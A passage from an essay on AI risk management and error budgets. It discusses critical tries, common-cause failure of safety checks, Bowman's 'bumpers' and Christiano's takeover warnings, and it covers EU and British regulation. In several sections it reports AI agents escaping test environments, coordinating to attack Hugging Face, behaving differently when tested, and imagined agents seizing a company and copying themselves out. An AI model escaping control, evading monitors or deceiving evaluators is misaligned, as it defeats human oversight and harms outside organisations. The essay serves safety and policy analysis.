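The philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2024), in *On "first critical tries" in AI alignment*, accepts the basic logic but shows that it implies less than people often think. Sipping from a bottle of water is also a critical try, since poison would kill the drinker, but hardly anyone worries because poison is so unlikely. Calling something a critical try therefore doesn't show that failure is likely. People might also learn beforehand, for example by catching an AI system in a failed attempt to take over. And they sometimes get something complicated right the first time, as with the moon landing, by practicing in safer conditions that are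 similar enough to the real ones. This leaves open whether any safe test of a very powerful AI system is similar enough.

Carlsmith also asks whether a critical try has to happen at all. He defines it as the first time AI systems have a "decisive strategic advantage", which is roughly the ability to kill or disempower everyone if they try. They could have it in four ways:

| Who could take over | What would have to go wrong | How people might prevent it |
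|---|---|---|
| One AI system alone | That system tries | Keep the rest of the world strong enough to stop any single system |
| Several systems working together | They all try, and they coordinate | Stop them from communicating freely, and rely less on AI to restrain other AI |
| Several systems acting separately within a short time | Many seek power at about the same time | Harder, because cutting off communication isn't enough |
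| Several systems acting separately over a long time | Many seek power, perhaps months apart | Notice and contain each case before the next |

Planning for survivable errors fits the last row best. If one system escapes in March and another in September, people have six months to deal with the first. OpenAI began stopping its agents eight days after the break-in at Hugging Face started. That delay would be short enough for escapes six months apart, but not for several in one week.

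Carlsmith thinks people should aim to keep any single AI system from ever being able to take over. This is probably the best reply to the first-critical-try argument, because a failure by one system would then be survivable. But people may need powerful AI systems to restrain other powerful AI systems, which makes the cases in the second and third rows of the table more likely. The Hugging Face attack is discouraging because hundreds of agents found a way to cooperate even though they were supposed to work alone.

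### Problems that don't show themselves

Engineers usually build something, see what goes wrong and fix it. John Wentworth, an AI safety researcher, argues in *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* (2022) that if this method works for AI, people will probably be fine, because developers will use it anyway. Most of the danger is therefore in cases where the method doesn't work, such as when nobody can see the problem.

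Two years earlier, Wentworth had given the example of a user who asks an AI model for a cheap fusion generator that people can build in a garage. The design works, and the user shares it online. It is also easy to turn into a bomb. The model would have said so if asked, but nobody thought to ask. Every test of the generator would have succeeded, and by the time anyone discovered the danger, the plans would have spread widely.

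Training can also make faults harder to see. When people reward a model for answers that look good, they reward well-hidden mistakes as much as correct answers. GPT-4o learned to flatter users from their approval, and the flattery was obvious to anyone who chatted with it for a while. But a model could learn a subtler way to please people that they never recognize as a fault.

A model may also behave differently when it recognizes a test. Paul Christiano, who helped invent the method of training AI on human feedback, said in a November 2026 lecture that AI systems already adjust their behavior to what an evaluator seems to want (Gibbs, 2026, *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*).

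A hidden fault makes the correction time much longer than the developer planned. If the fault behind the break-ins in the hypothetical release stayed hidden for a year, the tolerable *k* would fall from 10 to about 0.1.

One reply to Wentworth is that developers can estimate how much they are missing. Software engineers sometimes do this by planting known faults in a program and counting how many of them reviewers find, a method called error seeding. Suppose reviewers find 8 out of 10 planted faults, along with 40 real ones. If the real faults are equally hard to find, there are probably about 50 of them, of which about 10 are still hidden. AI developers can do something similar by training a model to have a secret goal and asking a separate team to discover it.

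Error seeding works for faults that resemble the planted ones. People can only plant faults they have thought of, so nobody would have planted the fusion bomb. Seeding can therefore show that a search is poor, but a good result doesn't show that the developer looked for the right things.

### One cause that defeats every check

Developers usually plan to use several safeguards, so that one can catch what another misses. Suppose a developer runs three checks on every new model, and each check misses 20% of dangerous faults. If the checks miss faults for unrelated reasons, the chance that all three miss the same fault is

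0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.008, or 0.8%.

Now suppose there is also a 5% chance that a single cause defeats all three checks. Engineers call this a common-cause failure. The chance of missing a fault becomes

0.05 + 0.95 × 0.008 = 0.0576, or about 5.8%.

That is about seven times as high. A developer that assumed the checks were independent when estimating its risk would use up most of an error factor of 10 on this one mistake.

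More checks of the same kind barely help. A fourth check that also misses 20% of faults would lower the total from 5.8% to about 5.2%, and no number of further checks could bring it below 5%. Halving the chance of the common cause would lower the total to about 3.3%. A developer with money for one more safeguard should therefore look for one that would fail for a different reason, even if it is a little worse on its own.

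Several things could plausibly cause a frontier model's safeguards to fail together. A model that recognizes when people are testing it might pass every test of its behavior. An agent that steals an administrator's password might be able to switch off several monitors. If a developer uses copies of one model to run all its checks, those copies share blind spots. Managers facing a deadline may shorten every check at once, which no technical safeguard would prevent.

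The developer could test for this problem by planting faults. Out of 100 planted faults, about one should get past all three checks if the checks are independent, and about six if they share the 5% common cause. If four or more get past, that would be strong evidence that the checks are failing together, because independent checks would miss that many only about 1% of the time. But the test works only if the planted faults can trigger the common cause. If a clever model could fool all three checks, clumsy planted faults wouldn't reveal it.

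Failures can also share a cause outside the developer. The Financial Stability Board found that a few companies supply most of the specialized chips, cloud services and trained models behind generative AI, according to *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026), a report for the World Internet Conference, an international organization based in China. If many banks rely on the same supplier, one failure could hit them all at once. They couldn't then back each other up, so less harm would be survivable than a bank-by-bank estimate suggests.

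Carlsmith notes that a war or a natural disaster might give many AI systems a better chance of seizing power at the same moment, even if they never communicated. One system's attempt could also encourage others to try. Measurements of how often single agents misbehave in normal conditions would give a developer no reason to expect several attempts at once.

### When no single release is the mistake

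An error budget applied to each release can also miss harm that builds up across releases. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could lose control of their future without any AI system trying to seize it.

Governments serve people partly because they need taxpayers and soldiers, and companies do so partly because they need workers and customers. As AI took over more of this work, both would have less reason to look after people, and people would have less power to object. These changes could reinforce each other. For example, companies that depend less on human workers might use their profits to lobby for rules that reduce human control further. People might eventually be unable to reverse the process, even though each step had looked sensible.

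Suppose each new release moves 2% of the important decisions that people still make to AI systems. Each release would easily pass a test of whether people could bear its effects, but after 35 releases, AI systems would make more than half of those decisions. No single release would be the obvious one to withdraw, and withdrawing only the latest would return a small share of the decisions to people.

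Rollback may not restore the skills people have lost either. Qiao and colleagues describe an experiment in which nearly 1,000 high school students practiced mathematics, some with an AI tutor that could give them answers. The tutor improved their practice scores, but after the researchers took it away, those students scored about 17% lower on exams than students who had never used it. A company that has let an AI model do its accounting for five years might likewise discover the loss of skill only when it tries to switch back.

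The best reply to Kulveit and colleagues is that slow changes give people time to respond. For gradual harms, Qiao and colleagues recommend tracking the effects on different groups and adjusting how people use AI, with measures such as support for workers who need new jobs. A regulator could also limit the total change across all releases, much as Google adds up every failed query in a quarter.

That would require knowing what to measure and how much of the change AI had caused. In South Korea, employment among people aged 15 to 29 fell by 285,000 between June 2022 and June 2026, and 268,000 of those jobs were in industries highly exposed to AI. But Qiao and colleagues warn that the Bank of Korea's study can't separate the effect of AI from other changes in hiring. A regulator that waits for clear proof may face Collingridge's dilemma, because by then the economy will depend on the technology.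 The people who would have to vote for a correction may also have lost some influence.

### The case for bumpers

Sam Bowman, a researcher at Anthropic, argues in Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers* that developers can catch and fix misaligned models without fully understanding how to align them. The name comes from the barriers that keep a beginner's bowling ball out of the gutter. Bowman's proposal is for AI systems at about the level of human experts, and works as follows:

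1. The developer trains a model and tries to make it helpful, honest and harmless.
2. During training, it runs many kinds of checks. Some test the model's behavior, while others look for signs of bad intentions in the model's internal workings.
3. If a check finds a warning sign, the developer looks for the cause in the training data or the rewards.
4. It returns to an earlier point in training, changes what seems to have caused the problem, and trains the model again.
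5. It repeats this until the checks find nothing. If the model keeps failing in the same way, the developer changes its plan.
6. After release, it keeps monitoring the model and goes back to step 3 if it sees a serious warning sign.

Bowman accepts that no single check is reliable enough. But to get past half a dozen good ones, a model would have to keep its intentions out of its written reasoning and its internal workings. It would also have to tell real opportunities from fake ones while people regularly inspected its work. Bowman thinks no model at this level could do all of that.

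This is a good answer to Wentworth's objection, because the checks don't rely on waiting for harm. It also addresses common-cause failure, since the checks work in different ways. Bowman wants researchers to test the whole set by building misaligned models that try to survive it. If one succeeds, the checks aren't good enough, but if none does, that is only indirect evidence of safety, because real misalignment could take many other forms.

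How much a clean result proves depends on how often training goes wrong in the first place. Suppose the developer retrains until a model passes its three checks, and well-aligned models always pass. The next table shows the chance that the model it ends up with is misaligned:

| Share of training attempts that produce a misaligned model | If the checks are independent | With a 5% common cause |
|---|---|---|
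| 10% | 0.09% | 0.6% |
| 50% | 0.8% | 5.4% |
| 90% | 6.7% | 34% |

The checks make a small risk much smaller if alignment usually works, but if it usually fails, even good checks leave a worrying chance that the model that finally passes is a misaligned one they failed to catch. The method is therefore most useful when alignment is neither trivial nor extremely difficult, which is the case Bowman has in mind.

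The table is too optimistic if the developer keeps adjusting training until the alarms stop, because this can select for models that avoid setting them off. Bowman recognizes this problem. A developer with excellent versions of all the checks could plausibly repeat the process thousands of times without weakening them much, but a handful of repetitions could produce a dangerous model that passes if there are only two or three checks and some bad luck.

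Bowman, writing when Claude 3.7 was a recent model, saw essentially no natural cases of misalignment that thorough testing before release clearly couldn't have caught. Later experience is more mixed. Anthropic's early assessment of Claude Mythos Preview missed its most worrying behavior, but monitoring during internal use found it, as intended in step 6. This record also wouldn't include a model that had fooled every check.

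### What small failures can teach

The other main argument that mistakes can be corrected is that AI systems will fail in small ways before they can fail in large ones. A weak system that tries to deceive people will probably do it badly, and researchers can study what went wrong. Christiano argued in 2022 that developers would learn a lot about alignment from this kind of trial and error. He criticized Yudkowsky for often conflating having one critical try with being unable to learn anything before it.

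Yudkowsky agrees that people learn from earlier failures, but doubts that they learn enough. NASA, for example, had decades of earlier missions to learn from when it built the $813 million Mars Observer, but lost contact with it in 1993, three days before it was due to enter orbit around Mars. Fuel and oxidizer had most likely leaked slowly into the same pipes during 11 months in space, then exploded when the engine restarted. Engineers hadn't learned about this fault from earlier probes, and testing on Earth didn't recreate it.

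An estimate can be wrong about the size of the harm, as one was when the United States tested a nuclear bomb called Castle Bravo in 1954. *Which Future?* (Nielsen 2026) recounts that the bomb's designers expected an explosion of 6 megatons and got 15, an error of only a factor of 2.5. They had assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would contribute almost nothing, but it contributed a great deal. The fallout seriously exposed more than a thousand people to radiation and caused deaths, though their number is disputed. The country survived and learned from the test, but that did not undo the harm to the people under the fallout.

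Both cases support Yudkowsky, but they were chosen because something went wrong. The moon landing and many successful probes show that practice can be enough. Whether it is enough for AI depends on how well lessons from one model apply to the next. Developers can partly measure this by recording predictions in advance, as OpenAI did for GPT-5.4. If such predictions often fail between ordinary releases, there is little reason to trust them for a model far more capable than people.

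A small failure is also useful only if people act on it. OpenAI's warnings in May and June didn't prevent the attack on Hugging Face in July. The company learned much more from the attack than from the warnings, which is a bad sign for any later warning that comes before something people can't survive.

### Christiano's warning

By November 2026, Christiano, who had joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, was much less confident that people would have time to learn. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) reports that in the first of three lectures in Toronto, he said there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". In a takeover, AI systems would make the important decisions, and even a president would be powerless to stop them. Christiano put the risk over those three years at "something like a coin flip" if development continued as fast as possible.

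A week later, Patel (2026) published *Paul Christiano*, an interview in which Christiano put the risk for the next year closer to 10% than to 1%. He also saw perhaps a one-in-three chance of superintelligence (AI much better than people at almost everything) within a year unless developers slowed down. He was speaking as a private citizen, not for the board.

These figures are based on the assumption that AI will soon do much of the work of improving AI, which could greatly speed up progress. Gibbs reports Christiano's scenario in which AI goes from having fairly moderate effects to being "superhuman" in a few months. This would be a serious problem for the bumpers method, which Bowman intended for systems that aren't much smarter than people. It would also leave little time to repeat the cycle of finding a fault, retraining and testing again. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 seven weeks after canceling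 GPT-6.1 Astra. If each cycle takes that long, a developer would get fewer than four in six months.

Christiano says correction could also fail because companies and governments probably aren't good enough at noticing that something is going wrong. He adds that an AI system resisting a shutdown could recruit human allies and create confusion, and ordinary people might not be able to tell whether they were seeing a dangerous AI or a government abusing its power. The developer could then no longer measure the formula's correction time in a drill, because the system it was trying to stop would be working to lengthen it.

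Staged access wouldn't help much either. Häggström (2026), in *Timelines are getting crazy short*, summarizes Christiano's scenario as a much worse version of the Hugging Face incident, in which agents inside an AI company take control of it and copy themselves elsewhere. This could happen without the company releasing the model to anyone. Before letting the model work internally, and perhaps before finishing its training, a developer worried about this would need to decide how much error it could survive.

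Christiano's proposed response is nevertheless close to the idea of a survivable error. *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Christiano wants developers to stop improving their training algorithms until they can protect those algorithms from theft, which would take months and possibly a year. A theft would be as permanent as publishing a model's weights, and if an enemy stole the methods, the United States could no longer slow down safely even after discovering a serious danger. Christiano said that "extremely unsophisticated actors" had recently gained access to systems at both OpenAI and Anthropic.

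Before developers do anything that might require stopping, they should make sure that they can stop. Gibbs quotes Christiano as saying that "we may already be in the regime where our brakes are not good enough". If that is right, developers should improve their brakes without waiting for evidence of harm.

Two early responses mostly agree with Christiano. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, writes that apart from the timing, the world Christiano describes is remarkably close to the one he might have described in 2016. Häggström thinks there are enough signs of an imminent surge in AI progress to take the possibility very seriously. Neither response adds much independent support for the probabilities, since both writers were already worried and were responding to the same interview.

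There are good reasons to doubt the exact figures. Christiano acknowledged that few people share his view on pausing. A year without a takeover would barely show whether 10% or 1% was the better estimate, since such a year would have a 90% chance of occurring under the first and a 99% chance under the second. But the case for better brakes doesn't depend much on that difference, because even a 1% chance of losing control of civilization in one year would justify several months' work on security.

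Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist of UK AISI, was less definite in a June 2026 interview with Reed. He said that the leading companies' combined plans for controlling superintelligence could work, but that nobody has a strong argument that they will. He expects a "phase shift" as models become more intelligent than people. If he is right, lessons from weaker models may stop applying just when mistakes become permanent.

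### When no amount of harm is bearable

Qiao and colleagues propose a way to sort risks that helps show where correction is enough. They judge urgency by how often a harm occurs, how quickly it spreads and how long people have to intervene. They judge consequences by how many people a harm could affect, how long it would last and whether anyone could reverse it. They set no numerical limits for either. The third column below adds what an error budget could contribute:

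| Type of risk | Priority for Qiao and colleagues | Use of an error budget |
|---|---|---|
| Less urgent, local and easy to correct | Routine management and regular review | Works much as it does at Google |
| Urgent but fairly local | Contain the harm quickly | Works if the developer notices the harm soon enough |
| Widespread and slow to build up | Monitor for a long time and adjust early | Needs a limit on the total across many releases |
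| Urgent, widespread and hard to reverse | Test before release and prepare to intervene | Can't justify a release by itself |

A model can belong in several rows, because it might invent facts every day and also be able to help with a biological attack. The rating can also be wrong. Before July 2026, a badly contained hacking test might have looked like a routine problem for OpenAI's own staff, but one then became an attack on another company. A developer unsure about a risk should use the stricter row until it has evidence for the more lenient one.

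*B* may have no meaningful value for risks in the last row. A developer can't say that people could bear 0.3 human extinctions, and setting *B* to zero would forbid anything with the slightest chance of causing one. If so, the developer needs a rule that doesn't depend on bearable harm.

One option is a separate limit on probability. A regulator might allow a release only if the chance of an irreversible disaster is below 1 in 10,000. If the developer's estimate is 1 in a million, it could be 100 times too low before the release broke the limit. This factor of 100 resembles the earlier *k*, but the calculation leaves out correction time because the disaster could not be corrected. The limit would also have to cover all releases together, since a hundred releases that each carried a risk of 1 in 10,000 would carry a total risk of about 1%.

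The developer can't check such an estimate against experience. Experts' forecasts for a pandemic, a much more familiar danger, differed by a factor of 200. An error factor of 100 might therefore be too small, and nobody would find out until it was too late to correct the mistake.

Another option is to add safeguards before release until the risk is low enough. Suppose a new model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of containing a fault that would cause such a disaster. With three independent checks that each miss 20% of faults, the chance of releasing a model with that fault falls to 1 in 125,000. With the 5% common cause, it falls only to about 1 in 17,000. That would meet a limit of 1 in 10,000 but not one of 1 in 100,000, and adding more checks with the same weakness could never bring the risk below the stricter limit.

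The third option is prohibition. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025) sets out MIRI's view that if researchers build superintelligence with anything like current methods, the expected result is human extinction, and it calls for an aggressive policy response. If MIRI is right, no safeguard available today would be good enough, and the only sensible error budget would be zero. A Lawfare review of a book by Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares describes their proposed halt as drastic and notes that they are confident of disaster but spend little time forecasting when such AI might arrive.

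A ban can be a mistake too. It might delay medical discoveries that would have saved many lives, and a country that ignores it might take the lead. People can lift a ban if it turns out to be unnecessary, but they can't undo the harm caused by the delay. A ban can also be much narrower than a halt to all AI research. Christiano wants developers to stop training bigger and smarter models for now, while they keep using the ones they have. Qiao and colleagues, including contributors from Alibaba, Baidu and Huawei, want caution in work that could lead to superintelligence until there is adequate evidence that people could control it.

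The right choice depends on what the developer can show. If it has good evidence that the risk is already close to the limit, more safeguards may be enough, provided they fail for different reasons. If it can't support even a rough estimate, such as 1 in 1,000, it doesn't know the level of risk that more safeguards would start from, and it has no figure to compare with a probability limit. Of the three rules, it could then follow only a temporary ban on that step.

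## Who would set the limit, and who bears the harm within it?

An error budget, unlike a temporary ban, requires somebody to choose a figure for bearable harm. In the invented release, *B* was 20 break-ins. The developer might consider that modest, while a hospital that suffered one of them might consider it far too many.

So far, developers have mostly set the limit themselves. European rules call for them to leave room for error in their risk assessments, but don't specify how much.

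### The European Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most advanced models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control over AI. A Code of Practice, finished in July 2025, describes one way to comply. Companies don't have to sign it, but according to CSET (2025), a research center at Georgetown University, regulators will assume that those that follow it are obeying the Act.

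The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, one part of the Code, contains the nearest existing rule to a survivable error budget. Under Measure 4.1, a developer defines tiers of risk, based mainly on what a model can do, and explains how it will use them to decide whether a risk is acceptable. When it applies them to a model, it has to include a safety margin, which is the distance kept between an assessed risk and the limit to allow for error in the assessment. The margin has to reflect:

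- changes in the source of the risk, such as a model that becomes more capable after the tests
- weaknesses in the assessment, such as tests that fail to bring out everything the model can do, or a poor record for similar assessments in the past
- safeguards that people might get around, switch off or subvert

The record of similar assessments provides evidence, which info-gap theory lacks, about whether a given *k* is large. For example, UK AISI found that a low token limit had made the best models' time horizon look about seven times too short. A developer that had made the same mistake would have good reason to allow for a sevenfold error in its next similar measurement.

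Measure 4.2 lets a developer proceed only if the risks are acceptable with the margin included. Otherwise it has to hold the model back, restrict it, withdraw it or recall it, "as necessary", then add safeguards and assess the risks again. The same applies if the developer can foresee that the risks will soon become unacceptable. Measure 5.1 lists staged access as an example of a safeguard but doesn't require it. A developer might start with vetted users, widen access as monitoring results come in, and keep the model's weights private at first.

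The developer also has to send the EU's AI Office a report on each model. Measure 7.2 requires the report to describe the safety margins and the foreseeable conditions under which the argument for release would no longer hold. This is close to requiring the developer to state how wrong its estimate could be, which it could do by reporting *k*, the correction time and the assumptions behind them.

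However, the Code doesn't require a number. Developers can estimate a risk as "moderate" or "critical", and nobody can calculate a risk ten times larger than "moderate". Measures 4.1 and 4.2 also set no maximum correction time and don't require developers to consider how much harm people could bear. Outsiders may not learn what margin a developer chose, because companies have to publish only summaries of their reports, and only under limited conditions, according to CSET.

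Tech Policy Press' *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the Code's signatories. X signed only the safety chapter, and Meta had not signed. The Act still binds companies that reject the Code, but they have to show their compliance another way.

### Enforcement so far

The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand information, test models, order a developer to reduce a risk, and have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026).

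The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). Asked about OpenAI's agents on 11 September, a Commission spokesman said that in extreme cases "we can also restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". According to Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, this was the first time the Commission had publicly raised a recall in connection with specific incidents. The European Commission says it usually starts with technical discussions, its "first tool of choice", and uses formal powers when discussion isn't enough.

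On 6 December, the European Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026), which cites Bloomberg. Agents from both companies had broken out of test environments and attacked other organizations. The investigations could open in December or January, but officially the Commission had only asked questions and was still assessing the answers. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since.

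The Act exempts research, and these attacks happened during testing. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) questions whether the Act covers such escapes at all. Stanciuc reports that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. If the exemption applies, the law would cover a model's release but not the tests in which OpenAI's agents did their best-known damage. Signatories of the Code have promised more, since Measure 4.2 also covers a model's development and use.

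The Commission may also lack the staff to check what companies tell it. Its evaluation unit had 36 people when enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). The experts who led the drafting of the safety chapter had recommended 100 people for the AI safety unit. Uuk describes an open letter to EU leaders arguing that the most demanding duties rest on companies' own declarations, and that the EU needs the means to verify those declarations.

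### What developers have chosen

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored the safety policies of 12 AI companies on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores ran from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. No company defined acceptable risk by combining a probability with a severity, or documented how it had decided what was acceptable. The criteria are demanding for such a young industry, and some companies have since revised their policies.

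*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., April 2026), a later review, suggests that the weakness remains. It found that developers often leave out safety margins, even though the European Code requires them, but it doesn't give the number of developers who do this. A company might apply a margin without describing it in its policy, but then nobody outside the company could tell whether the margin had shrunk.

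A few companies do give figures. xAI's threshold for misuse is more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage from weapons of mass destruction or from cyberterrorist attacks on critical infrastructure. OpenAI, as Stelling and colleagues report, counts harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. A developer that based its bearable harm on OpenAI's financial figure instead of xAI's would raise its tolerable *k* at least 200-fold without making anybody safer. Neither company presents its figure as an amount of harm it would accept or gives an acceptable probability for it.

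xAI's policy of August 2025 also set numerical criteria for accepting a model's risk. In one of them, the model had to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biological and chemical weapons. An outsider could check this fairly easily, which is more than most safety policies allow. But the figure limits how often a safeguard fails, not how much harm follows. If a model answered 1 in 20 such questions and each attempt were independent, a criminal who tried 20 wordings would have about a 64% chance of getting at least one answer.

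### What British banks have to show

British financial regulators have a rule that comes closer to a survivable error budget. Since March 2022, banks, insurers and some other firms have had to identify their important services, such as payments, and set an "impact tolerance" for each. An impact tolerance is the most disruption a service can suffer before the harm becomes intolerable, and it always includes a length of time.

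The firm must assume that a disruption will happen, however good its precautions. It identifies the people, systems and suppliers that each service depends on, then tests whether it could recover in time under severe but plausible conditions. If it couldn't, it must fix the weakness. Firms had until 31 March 2025 to make sure they could stay within their tolerances.

Suppose a bank decides that its customers could manage without card payments for 12 hours, but restoring the system takes 20 hours in a test. The bank would have to recover faster or give customers another way to pay, even if it had evidence that failures are rare.

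An AI developer could run the same kind of test. In the invented release, the developer expected one break-in every two days, so it would reach 20 after 40 days if its estimate was right. To survive a rate ten times higher, it would have to set its tolerance at four days, and a drill that took six days would fail.

The British rules also distinguish between kinds of harm. The Prudential Regulation Authority, part of the Bank of England, focuses on the firm's soundness and the stability of the financial system, while the Financial Conduct Authority focuses on customers and markets. A bank that answers to both may therefore need two tolerances for the same service. The bank chooses its tolerances, but its board has to approve them and regulators can challenge them. An AI developer could similarly set two limits, one for losses that would threaten the company and another, probably lower, for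 harm to outsiders.

A time limit works less well for AI than for banks. An interruption to payments is obvious, and most of the harm stops when the service returns. A model can do harm while working as designed, and the harm may continue after the developer switches the model off. A developer would therefore also need limits on the number of harms and on lasting harm.

British firms also carry out reverse stress tests. In an ordinary stress test, a bank picks a bad event, such as a fall in house prices, and calculates its losses. In a reverse stress test, it assumes its business has failed and works back to events that could have caused the failure. If any of these events is too likely, the bank has to do something about it.

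For the invented release, the developer would start with 20 break-ins and ask what could cause them. It would expect that many if the break-in rate were ten times the estimate, or if the rate were twice the estimate, correction took eight days instead of four, and people used the model two and a half times as much as planned. A popular launch over a holiday weekend might cause all three of these smaller errors. The developer wouldn't learn how likely the failure is, but it might find an ordinary combination of mistakes that nobody had considered.

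### Whose loss is it?

People harmed by an AI model may never have used it or agreed to any risk from it, whereas a bank knows most of the people its failures will hurt. When TSB's move to a new computer system in 2018 locked many customers out of their accounts, the bank could identify them, and it paid £32.7 million in redress. Regulators later fined it £48.65 million.

Hugging Face's staff had to repair the damage from OpenAI's hacking test, although Hugging Face had not volunteered for it. The attack was survivable for OpenAI, which released Astra less than two months later.

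California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the attack on 16 November 2026. His office argues in a press release, *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), that the public "should not be forced to bear the cost of protecting themselves" from OpenAI's experiments. The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack "entirely foreseeable", alleging that OpenAI knew its models were dangerous but tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight. It also alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs in the preceding weeks that its agents had escaped and were misusing other organizations' resources.

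One of the two claims is that OpenAI is a public nuisance, which under California law means that it interferes with rights shared by a community or many people. This claim suits cases of risk to outsiders fairly well, because the state can act for people who have no contract with OpenAI and may not know they were at risk. It isn't clear that a court will apply public nuisance law to a company's software tests. The other claim, under the state's Unfair Competition Law, is partly that OpenAI misled the public about its safety practices.

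Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, reports that Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from them. OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the suit appears to single out the company over a challenge every major AI lab has identified, and pointed to the reports and safeguards it has introduced since the attack. No court has ruled on the allegations.

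The complaint also alleges that OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but publicly disclosed only 27, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). If that is right, anyone relying on the public list would have underestimated the number of incidents about threefold. An error budget that tolerates a tenfold error would then have room for only about another threefold error from all other mistakes.

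The state is asking for a penalty of $2,500 for each violation by each of two defendants. If a court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations, the total would be $400,000, which is trivial for OpenAI. In that case, the orders to change its practices and surrender profits would matter much more than the penalties. The total could be far larger if the court counted violations differently, for example by the number of people misled.

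Even if a developer compensated everyone, a single figure for bearable harm could hide who was suffering. Suppose a tenth of the break-ins in the invented release hit hospitals, and people could bear only one of those. The developer should expect 0.2 hospital break-ins before it withdraws the model, so the largest tolerable *k* is 5 for hospitals, although it is 10 for break-ins overall. The developer would have to plan for the lower *k* or keep the model away from tasks that could affect hospitals. A budget that ignored differences in how much harm victims can bear would justify risks to small companies on the grounds that large ones can absorb losses.

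### Does a budget license harm?

A critic could say that a budget of 20 break-ins gives the developer permission to cause 20. The objection is serious because in software an error budget is an allowance that teams are free to use. Google has even taken an internal service offline on purpose after a quarter in which it was more reliable than promised, so that other teams wouldn't come to depend on it too much. Nobody should deliberately use up an allowance of break-ins in this way.

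Any release of a powerful model carries some risk, whether or not the developer states a limit. Stating the limit at least lets people object to it, but that is only a reason to disclose it. The victim of the third break-in still has a loss, even if the total stays below 20.

Liability would help with this if a developer had to pay for every harm it causes, including harm within the budget. *B* would then determine only when a release must stop, and the developer would have a reason to stay well below the limit. Suppose a break-in costs its victim $5 million on average. The developer in the invented release should expect to owe $10 million for the two break-ins before it can withdraw the model, so it would save money by preventing one of them for less than $5 million. This works only if the law doesn't treat staying within the budget as a defense.

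It also requires victims to know whom to sue. If only one in five can trace a break-in to the model, the developer should expect to pay $2 million of the $10 million. A company also can't pay more than it owns, which limits what victims can recover when the harm is very large.

Insurance could cover part of that gap. An insurer might also require tested withdrawal procedures or charge more for a long correction time, which would give developers a financial reason to act faster. But suppose a developer buys $100 million of cover, enough for 20 break-ins, and the true rate is 30 times the estimate, so that 60 occur. They would cost $300 million, and victims would bear whatever part of the remaining $200 million the developer couldn't pay. The insurer would also need a risk estimate to set its price, and its record of rare disasters would be no better than the developer's. Compulsory insurance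 therefore makes most sense for harms that are common enough to price.

### Can competition push the limit up?

A developer that accepts less risk than its competitors may release later and lose customers. Stelling and colleagues found that the OpenAI and Anthropic policies they assessed let each company consider its competitors' actions when judging its own safeguards. Anthropic argued in its policy that if another developer had already released a dangerous model without equivalent protection, "the incremental increase in risk attributable to us would be small".

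Small additions to risk can build up, as they can under Moonshot's similar argument for publishing its weights. If every developer allows itself 10% more risk than the riskiest available model poses, the accepted risk more than doubles after eight steps.

Developers can also raise the limit without pressure from competitors. Google's *Embracing Risk* accepts that a team struggling to launch new features may loosen its reliability target to get a larger error budget. That makes sense for a photo service, whose users get new features in exchange for a little reliability. It is much harder to defend if a launch earns the developer revenue while exposing strangers to more risk. Stelling and colleagues found that some AI companies had weakened their commitments over time without clear justification.

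The European Code limits this a little by making developers define their risk tiers in advance, which CSET argues stops them from adjusting their tolerance just before a release. They can still revise the policy, but must record what they changed and why. A stricter rule would let a developer tighten its limit at any time but loosen it only after a delay of, say, six months and with an outside body's approval. A limit chosen in calm conditions would then still apply when a competitor launched something better.

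Regulators could also set the limit themselves. Ziosi and colleagues note that in American aviation, the Federal Aviation Administration sets the acceptable rate of catastrophic accidents, and manufacturers work out how to build an aircraft that meets the standard. An AI regulator could similarly set *B* for each kind of harm and let developers choose how to stay within it, whether by testing more, limiting access or correcting mistakes faster. All developers would face the same limit, so a cautious company wouldn't lose customers to a rival that had chosen a higher one.

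A regulator can make mistakes too. It may know less about the models than the developers do, or give in to lobbying from companies that want a higher limit, and its rules apply only within its jurisdiction. But a regulator that sets only *B* has to decide how much harm people should have to bear. That is a political question that a company has no special right to answer, and a regulator can answer it without understanding a model better than its developer does.

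### Who could check?

A limit means little if only the developer measures compliance with it. AI companies have recently begun to let outsiders do some of the checking.

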